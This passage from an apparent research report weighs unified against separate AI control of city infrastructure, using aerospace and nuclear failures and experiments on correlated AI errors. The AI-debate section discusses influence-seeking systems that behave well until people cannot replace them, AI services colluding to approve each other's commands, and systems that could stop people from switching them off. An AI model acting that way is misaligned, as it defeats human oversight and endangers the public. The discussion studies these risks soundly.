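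Each unit shut down in response to the error, as its specification required. The active unit sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

Shutting down would have been reasonable after a random hardware fault, because the other unit would probably have been healthy. But the fault was a design error, so shutting down switched off two working units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates, and that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. The European Space Agency also promised to review how its systems manage double failures, according to its *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*.

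A standby program written by a second team might not have saved the flight. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, which also required a shutdown after any such error. Another team working from it could have made the same assumption about speed. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the fault, but nobody ran one on the units, and the full-flight simulations used software substitutes for them. The accident is strong evidence about identical programs that receive the same inputs, but weaker evidence about copies of an AI model in different city systems, which would often receive different inputs.

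### The A320 recall: one weakness in many aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries, according to the accident index NTSB Reports (2025). The event lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. According to the notice, it probably happened while control was passing between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, which move surfaces on the wings and tail.

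On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need, and that many other A320-family aircraft might be vulnerable. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets might be affected. The weakness lay in a particular type of computer running software version L104. European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight after 29 November, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that emergency order in July, warned that in the worst case the tail surfaces could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

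Radiation regularly flips bits in aircraft computers, and redundancy normally handles the errors. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a common design in which three channels make the same calculation and outvote one that has a flipped bit. Daniels, a safety engineer, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, but says this is a guess. US investigators had not published a final cause by May 2026, and the July directive still described the computer's malfunction as a possible contributing factor.

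Unlike the Ariane units, these computers did not fail together. The directives cite one pitch-down on one aircraft, and a particle strike in one computer does not affect the others. But the computers shared a weakness, so regulators had to stop all the affected aircraft at once as a precaution. A city that found a dangerous weakness in its single AI might similarly have to withdraw it from all 20 systems on the same day.

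Standard software also made the repair quick, because airlines could go back to the previous version, L103+. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255 before parts. The order covered 2,007 US aircraft, but only about 550 had configurations that might need the change. The city could recover as quickly only if it had kept its old controllers or another fallback in working order.

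### What the US nuclear regulator requires

Nuclear reactors have several redundant protection channels. If they all run the same software, one design error can disable them together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem since reactor owners began to install digital protection systems in the 1970s. Its staff consider it less of a problem with analogue equipment, which has no software and cannot combine as many functions.

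The NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes the policy in force since 1993. Applicants had to assume a common-cause failure and analyse its effect on each accident in the plant's safety report. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse backup that could perform the same function, or a different one that would serve, and was unlikely to fail for the same reason. The backup could be a lower-grade system, or an operator acting by hand if there was time. Control rooms also needed independent displays and manual controls for critical functions such as cooling the core.

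In May 2023, the NRC's commissioners approved a change that lets applicants make arguments based on risk. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2023) allows an applicant to show that a common-cause failure would not significantly affect risk, or that measures other than diversity adequately prevent or mitigate it. Otherwise, the plant still needs a diverse means. The staff had wanted to keep the manual controls as a firm requirement, because without them operators would have no way to act after the digital system failed. The approved version lets applicants propose an alternative if the plant has a "commensurate level of safety".

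The change does not allow a plant to rely on a calculation that its software will hardly ever fail. In 2022, NRC staff wrote that there was too little experience to quantify the probability of these failures with confidence, so they would not approve calculations that credited design techniques with lowering that probability in the most safety-significant equipment. Applicants can instead assume a deliberately high probability and calculate how much the risk of core damage rises. The chemical-plant example had the same difficulty, since which design was safer depended on how often one fault disabled both functions.

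The NRC's rules mainly concern redundant channels with identical software, but their method would also suit unified control. Under it, the city council would have to assume that its AI fails in all 20 systems at once and show what would still protect the public.

### Whether one well-verified controller can beat many poor ones

Supporters of a single controller can reply that 20 neglected programs from 20 vendors are a poor standard of comparison. A city that spent its whole safety budget on one controller might make it far more reliable than any of them. Testing alone could hardly show that it was reliable enough, because the failures that matter most are so rare. But *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, covers every input the specification allows, so it doesn't depend on waiting for rare failures.

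The main obstacle has been the labor of verification. Engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of the kind that can isolate partitions from one another. If AI models write more of these proofs, the labor may fall far enough for a city to run its systems on a well-verified shared platform. That would weaken the case for keeping 20 old computers just to separate the systems.

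A proof that a program cannot crash does not show that its answers are right. A proof also depends on the assumptions in its specification. To prove that the number in Ariane's software would always fit into 16 bits, engineers would have had to assume a maximum horizontal velocity. If they had used Ariane 4's maximum, the proof could have succeeded and Ariane 5 would still have broken up.

A proof of partitioning also doesn't rule out bad decisions by an AI that controls several partitioned programs. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* treats partitioning as non-interference among separate applications on a shared computer. In the city, such a proof could establish that the pump program cannot alter the flood-gate program. But if one AI controls both, its mistaken command can reach the gates through a channel the designers intended it to use. Rushby notes that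 any definition of partitioning for interacting functions has to allow intended communications. Putting a copy of the AI in each of 20 partitions would contain a crash, but all the copies could still misjudge the same kind of sensor reading.

To prove that the AI's judgement is sound, engineers would need a precise statement of what it should do in each situation and an understanding of how it will behave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They recommend compensating with other components, such as a *guard*, a strongly verified program that checks the system as it runs. A guard can be simple because it only has to keep the system within safe limits, such as a maximum pressure, not find the best action. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a similar design for AI in safety-critical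 industries, in which conventional systems called "Guardian Angels" would run in parallel with the AI and take over when the risk rises.

A guard is an independent check only if it has its own sensors and software and the AI cannot change its limits. A limit on the water level in a tank is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one for commands that are each safe alone and dangerous in combination. During a storm, for example, the AI might divert buses through an underpass and discharge the batteries that the underpass pumps will need. A guard would need data from several systems and a model of how they interact to catch this, so it would be harder to verify and more likely to share the AI's mistakes.

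## Arguments among AI researchers for one system and for many

AI researchers have mostly lacked data when debating whether many separate systems are safer than one, because they have in mind systems more capable than any that existed when they wrote. They also consider whether a controller might work well only as long as people can still switch it off, a possibility that engineers of aircraft and reactors could ignore. Some of their best-known arguments concern systems that no single controller commands, so it matters which form of sharing each argument assumes.

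### Correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that has automated much of its economy, government and armed forces. Occasionally one of these systems fails badly, and people repair the damage. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that people would eventually be unable to recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems go wrong together.

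Such a failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would respond badly to the shock and make it worse. Conditions would then differ more from those in the other systems' training data, so more systems would fail, changing conditions further. Frightened people would also make mistakes. In the city, misjudged pumping might flood streets that the traffic AI has only handled dry, and the resulting jams might keep repair crews from the pumps. This could happen even with 20 separate controllers running 20 different models.

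Christiano describes a second way for systems to fail together. Training tries a huge number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. It would have reason to keep working well while people could replace it, and to stop once they could not. Many such systems might therefore change their behaviour at about the same time without sharing a fault or exchanging a message. Their records from ordinary years would show no correlation. Testers can try to find inputs on which many programs are likely to fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but staging a convincing test in which people have lost the ability to recover is much harder.

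This second mechanism works only if training produces influence-seeking systems, and Christiano doesn't know how often it would. He finds it very plausible that they would appear by default, but notes that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending. The cascade could happen without influence-seeking systems, but only if systems affect one another strongly and have no good fallback. A city whose pumps revert to float switches would stop part of it. Christiano accepts that a large effort to reduce dependence on brittle machines could help, but warns that it might be very expensive.

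In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave two reasons why people might be unable to take work back from AI systems. They would have no other way of getting it done, and the systems could stop them. The first reason applies to any city that has scrapped its old controllers, even if its AI is harmless, while the second applies only if the AI resists.

Christiano thinks the danger is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and that a messy, distributed world gives influence-seeking systems more opportunities. If he is right, keeping a city's systems separate is not enough to protect it.

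### Separate services that check one another

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that separate systems can be safer if designers make them different enough. People want AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. Developers could therefore meet all of this demand with many systems that each have a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services* and contrasts it with a single general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

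The safety benefit comes from having some systems propose plans and others criticise them, so that any one critic can expose a bad plan. This works only if the critics differ from the proposers, and Drexler considers diversity essential to independent checks. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that stacking several safety techniques on one AI protects only to the extent that the techniques' failures are uncorrelated.

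Drexler argues that collusion is fragile, in response to the objection that capable systems might collude, with the critic approving whatever the proposer wants. He says collusion is harder when there are many different systems, when each makes one decision instead of a series, when they know little about one another and cannot observe one another's actions, and when any one of them can ruin the scheme by defecting. He suggests using fixed copies without memory and giving each only the information its task requires.

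That reply was written for systems that answer questions, and it applies poorly to the city's controllers, which act every few seconds, need up-to-date readings and can observe the effects of one another's commands. Collusion also wouldn't have to involve all 20. If the battery controller tried to charge at a dangerous rate, only the substation's controller would have to allow it.

Drexler's scheme could still include unified control. He expects comprehensive services to include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, and if that service issues the commands, it is a unified controller. He also warns that linked services might together behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

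His services are separate by task, but machines that do the same task would still share software. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which improve by pooling the whole fleet's experience. If engineers correct each new error promptly after it first appears, any given car in a fleet of N has at most a 1/N chance of encountering it. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, that is far better than each car learning from its own mistakes. But the calculation assumes that the error appears in one car first. If a clock change or a heat wave triggers it in all 100,000 cars at once, nobody can correct it in time.

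### Whether integrated agents would displace them

Even if separate services are safer, more efficient systems may outcompete them. In the first comment on *What failure looks like*, Wei Dai argues that AIs could coordinate with much less effort than human organisations, for instance by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, while others might let one AI control their whole economy in the hope of competing better. Christiano replied that this would worsen the risks described in his post without changing the overall picture.

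Drexler's counterargument was partly technical. In 2019 he argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because it would have to contain all their functions inside one opaque system, though he expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it. Large language models have weakened the technical argument. One general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers often make a specialised service by adapting such a model. Services built this way may have separate tasks and owners, but they resemble a single shared model more than the diverse critics Drexler wanted.

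The efficiency argument is also weaker for systems that hardly affect each other, unlike an aircraft's thrust and pitch. But a buyer may still integrate them if doing so brings savings every month and a rare joint failure would mostly harm other people.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Using the same algorithm can be good for each user but bad for all of them together, even without a rare disaster. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Their result applies to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, and not to unified control.

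In one model, two firms each hire one candidate, one after the other in random order. A firm can use its own method, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some plausible assumptions, however accurate the firms' own methods are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But the average quality of the two hires is lower when both firms use that algorithm than when neither does.

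Suppose there are three candidates, two good and one bad. Each firm's own method ranks the bad candidate first 30% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 50% of the time. For the shared algorithm, the figures are 10%, 52% and 38%. The shared algorithm is better at choosing a first candidate. It is also better at comparing the bad candidate with either good one, which it does correctly 64% of the time, against 60% for a firm's own method. Averaged over who hires first, the firms' chances of hiring the bad candidate are:

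| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own methods | 29% | 29% |
| Only A uses the shared algorithm | 18% | 33% |
| Both use the shared algorithm | 31% | 31% |

Firm A gains by switching from its own method of ranking candidates to a shared one, and firm B then gains by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than when they started. The loss comes from the second hire, because once the first firm has taken the top candidate, the second firm picks the next one on the same list and often gets the bad candidate. Its own method would have provided an independent ranking.

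The loss in this example is small, and losses of this kind are bounded. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) generalise the model and prove that firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half of the best possible total value. The bound depends on every firm being free to seek other advice, which is not possible for a pump under unified control.

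### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). Critics complain that if all firms use one algorithm, a candidate rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With separate algorithms, the ten can include someone whom every firm ranks second.

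Critics of monoculture also complain that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but point out that separate algorithms can shut out a group even if they don't all rank it last. They also think that bias is easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one ranking. They are not persuaded that monoculture encourages candidates to game the system, because with many algorithms a candidate can pick one firm and game its algorithm.

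They take the loss of information more seriously. In one set of simulations, they gave 1,000 candidates true values with a standard deviation of 1, and gave the firms estimates with errors of 0.5. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single estimate. But firms did best when they shared an *ensemble*, a single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates. With 20 firms, averaging independent errors of 0.5 reduces the error to about 0.11, and every firm can use that average for every decision, while a firm on its own uses only one of the 20 estimates.

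Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop trying unfamiliar options. If a good candidate does badly at first, an algorithm that always picks whoever looks best may never try that candidate again, whereas one of several separate algorithms might. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms again did better than one ordinary shared algorithm. An ensemble that pooled the separate algorithms' initial information chose considerably better candidates than either, and society learned about as much about who was best as it did with the separate algorithms.

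The researchers acknowledge a practical weakness in the ensemble reply. Someone has to keep producing the separate estimates, which may cost as much as running the separate systems did. The simulations also assume that the estimates have independent errors. If the errors are correlated, separate algorithms have less of an advantage over a single one, and an ensemble gains less from combining the estimates.

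### From hiring to pumps and flood gates

The argument about information also applies well to physical control. A city AI that combines several flood forecasts will usually predict better than a gate controller that uses only one forecast, and engineers can examine the city AI's decisions in one place.

The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it does not apply to a controller that runs pumps and flood gates. When one firm hires a candidate, the next firm has to choose someone else. A wrong command to the pumps does not prevent the same mistake at the flood gates. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a similar case, in which every film jury can give its prize to the same actor. A shared ranking would then exclude more actors than separate rankings would, although Hedden and Raghavan expect competition between awards to reduce the effect. They leave medicine and criminal justice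 to future work.

They also measure performance by the average quality of the people hired, so two bad hires count as exactly twice as bad as one. Physical harm often grows faster than the number of failures, for example when a city has more broken systems than repair crews. An ensemble could improve the city's decisions on average and still make days with many failures more common.

Hiring and safety also need opposite rules for combining the outputs of several models. A job candidate needs only one offer, so separate algorithms give the candidate more chances. In safety decisions, one refusal should be enough to stop a dangerous command. Suppose 20 models estimate the danger of opening a flood gate, and only one has the camera feed that shows people in the channel. That model's estimate is 100%, and the other 19 estimate 2%. The average is about 7%, so a controller that acts on anything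 below 10% would open the gate, while a controller that let any single model block the command would keep it shut.

Vetoes also block safe commands. If any one of the 20 models can veto a command, and each independently refuses 1% of safe ones, together they block about 18% of the city's safe commands. The city could reasonably average the models' forecasts and keep vetoes for the few commands that can kill people. One ensemble can apply both rules, but its vetoes would be independent checks only if they used a separate computer and separate data.

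### Few models or many agents

Policy reports have mostly focused on the risks of too little variety. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that reliance on a few AI models creates single points of failure. A fault in one model could affect several sectors at once, and even models from different companies may share vulnerabilities. The first report (2025) found little research on predicting or mitigating such failures.

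Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large general models on which AI agents run. They suggest that insurers exclude accumulated losses that they can't currently insure, such as those caused by an upstream model provider's failure. Market share shows how many customers one fault might reach, but not how likely the fault is or how many customers have a fallback. The figure also describes shared models and platforms rather than a single controller, because the providers don't issue commands to their customers' machines.

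Hammond and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about having many agents. In their report on multi-agent risks, they distinguish *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible aims get in each other's way, *conflict*, in which agents with different aims harm one another, and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they affect. In the city, the signals might send buses towards an underpass that the gates have just closed. Chargers and heat pumps that work for different customers might compete for a cable's remaining capacity. The battery and substation controllers might learn to approve each other's requests.

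A single controller with one consistent aim could remove the first two problems, which is much of the reason for building it. It would not remove the third, because an AI that grants permission for its own requests will always approve them, without any collusion. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers model both single points of failure and unexpected failures among interacting agents. A city that unifies only some of its systems could face both risks.

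### Mistakes and wrong aims

A unified controller can be dangerous in two ways. It may have the right aim but make the same mistake in every system at once, or it may pursue a wrong aim when no person or device can refuse its instructions. These researchers disagree in large part because some focus on the first danger and others on the second.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If a faulty flood forecast shuts down the city's transport, pumps and batteries, the council has lost control of them even though no one else has gained it. The familiar remedies are better forecasts, different sensors and a tested fallback.

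If the AI has the wrong aim, better forecasts don't help, and an ensemble of 20 excellent models would only pursue that aim more competently. A fallback helps if the AI can't disable it. In *What failure looks like*, military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem. The city would need people or devices that can cut off the AI's commands without going through the AI.

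The wrong aim can also come from the people in charge. If a council ordered the water cut off to a district that had voted against it, some pump operators might refuse, but an obedient controller would carry out the order within seconds. Operators who can refuse will sometimes refuse a correct order too, perhaps during a flood, when there is no time to persuade them.

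## Experiments on whether separate systems fail together

Merging a city's 20 controllers adds less risk if they were already likely to fail together. Researchers have measured how often separately built programs fail together since the 1980s, and they have recently run similar tests on AI models. These experiments all test separate programs, or separate copies of a shared model, that take no commands from one another, so none of them involves unified control.

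### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions at once and taking the majority answer. The usual argument for this method, called *N-version programming*, assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

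Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The programs had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

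Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come simply from bad habits shared by students at one university. Many came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. But the same mistake doesn't always make programs fail on the same inputs.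 Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but only eight joint failures.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, which is also Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Another possibility was that compilers and testing catch individual slips but miss shared misconceptions.

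### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments that reported failure rates. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had also tested 20 programs, written at four universities using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and had to reject the assumption that the programs failed independently.

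The critics pointed out that identical faults were rare in their latest programs. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote fails when most programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code.

They also stressed that they had never called N-version programming useless. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%. Based on the individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001% if failures had been independent. Voting therefore removed some 94% of failures but left roughly 40 times as many as expected under independence.

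That may be good enough for street lights, but US regulators in practice allow critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at such low rates.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made it cheap to write the same program several times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in three languages, for 69 programs in all. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures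 were independent.

The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the AI-written programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems or were written in different programming languages.

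Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. On average, the groups failed on 131 inputs in a million and single programs on 387, which the researchers consider strong evidence that voting is useful. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that program. Voting helped less with the shared mistake, and 32% of the groups still failed on at least one input, compared with 44% of single programs.

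In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed. On average, about two-thirds of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows.

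A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, a proportion that fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Using several programming languages helped a little. Varying the prompt, even by asking for unconventional solutions, made hardly any difference. A city that wants diversity from AI-written controllers would therefore do best to use different models. But the best model, working alone, solved 98% of its problems, and no mixture did better.

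The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most of these patterns came from the same basic misunderstanding. Test results can therefore make programs look more diverse than they are. On the other hand, the comparison with chance treats all tests of one type as equally hard, so hard tests would produce some of the overlap even if the models had nothing in common.

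### Whether different models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler test, which is to count how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

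After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions, and sharing a basic design added about 8 more points. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models.

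Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked them at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interview were probably unsuitable for the job, so the gap reflects all agreement among the models, not only shared errors.

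Good models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

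Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is 0.46. For two models that are right only half the time, c_exp is 0.333, and the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.85.

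By this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The coding experiment seems to show the opposite, because its strongest models had the most distinctive failures. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that those models avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the trend. The few questions that good models miss may have one especially tempting wrong option. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error. The evidence that different models share many mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that better models will always share more.

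### Using one model to check another

Shared mistakes matter most when one model is supposed to catch another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%.

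A city that has one AI approve another's commands would want to know how independent that check is. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this when one AI model looks for flaws in software written by another. Testers would compare how often the checking model misses flaws introduced by the writing model with how often it misses flaws planted independently. If the two rates are equal, the check is independent for that kind of flaw. If the checking model misses 30% of the writing model's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the writing model's flaws get past it three times as often as they would if the check were independent.

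Buying the two models from different companies would not be enough to establish independence. Ghanem cites both coding experiments in support but acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models that write, defend and attack the same software fail together. A conventional guard program would not share the models' training.

### Fifty drivers running one model

Copies of a model can also cause trouble together even when none of them makes an obvious mistake. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, simulated 50 commuters who chose between two identical roads every day. Each commuter was a separate copy of the model GPT-5.4 mini, with a record of its own recent trips. If n of the 50 took a road, the trip on it took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. The trip therefore took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all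 chose the same road.

The researchers varied the message that every commuter received each morning, and later gave two of the messages to groups of 20 people. These are the average travel times in minutes:

| Message | 50 AI agents | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 62 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | not tested |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 | 62 |

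After the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each copy predicted a rush to the other road. With 47 cars on one road and three on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any switched, and the pattern remained after 100 rounds. The agents also acted alike without a report. Nearly all of them changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads.

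The people had more varied habits. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so these tendencies largely cancelled out. In groups of 20 agents that received the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people. The experiment doesn't prove that varied habits kept the people balanced, and they also earned a bonus for short trips.

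Warning a quarter or half of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where the other agents saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of the agents that saw only travel times took the less crowded road, compared with about 4% of the warned agents. If 30% of a group receives the warning, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. The city could therefore get some diversity from a shared model by sending different messages to different copies, but it would have to measure how the copies respond beforehand and again after every update.

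The agents' performance depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither model's agents settled permanently on one road. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, the average trip under the warning fell to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents using a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip. All the agents were also told to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

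When people and agents shared the roads, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, trips averaged 44 minutes for the people and 80 minutes for the agents. Anyone relying on an agent would have had a longer commute than those who drove themselves, although the group's average of 71 minutes looks moderate.

### Giving each agent a different number

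In November 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari published *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, a study of 16 agents that each had one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. The researchers made the larger server fail and then recover while a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, in every group, none of the 12 agents with unfinished jobs tried the recovered server unless their instructions explained that it might come back. When the researchers added that explanation to a more detailed status report, 99% of the agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 tried it. Copies of one model can thus all miss an opportunity that a single agent behaving differently would have discovered for the rest. Hedden and Raghavan raised a similar concern about shared hiring algorithms.

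Sharing the discovery caused crowding. In another test, nine agents still had jobs to run, and the recovered server had room for six jobs and the other server for two. When the agents saw a record of one success on the recovered server, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it, so three jobs failed while the other server sat idle. An agent that chose the idle server would have been certain to succeed. All five models in the study left some capacity unused after seeing such a record.

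The researchers then kept the record the same and gave each agent a number, with no instructions on how to use it. In some groups every agent had the same number, and in others the numbers differed. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests across both servers, and the groups finished more jobs. The agents chose each server about as often as before, so the gain came from making different choices at the same moment. If nine agents all go to the six-job server half the time and all go to the two-job server the other half, they finish an average of four jobs. If five always go to the larger server and four to the smaller one, they finish seven. Britain's random delays for car chargers work in much the same way.

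A single controller would not need random numbers. It could send 25 cars down each road every day, or seven jobs to the larger server and two to the smaller one. These two experiments are therefore stronger evidence against a shared model than against unified control. They don't test what happens when the controller acts on a false reading, which could lead it to send all 50 cars down one road.

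## Experiments comparing one coordinator with many agents

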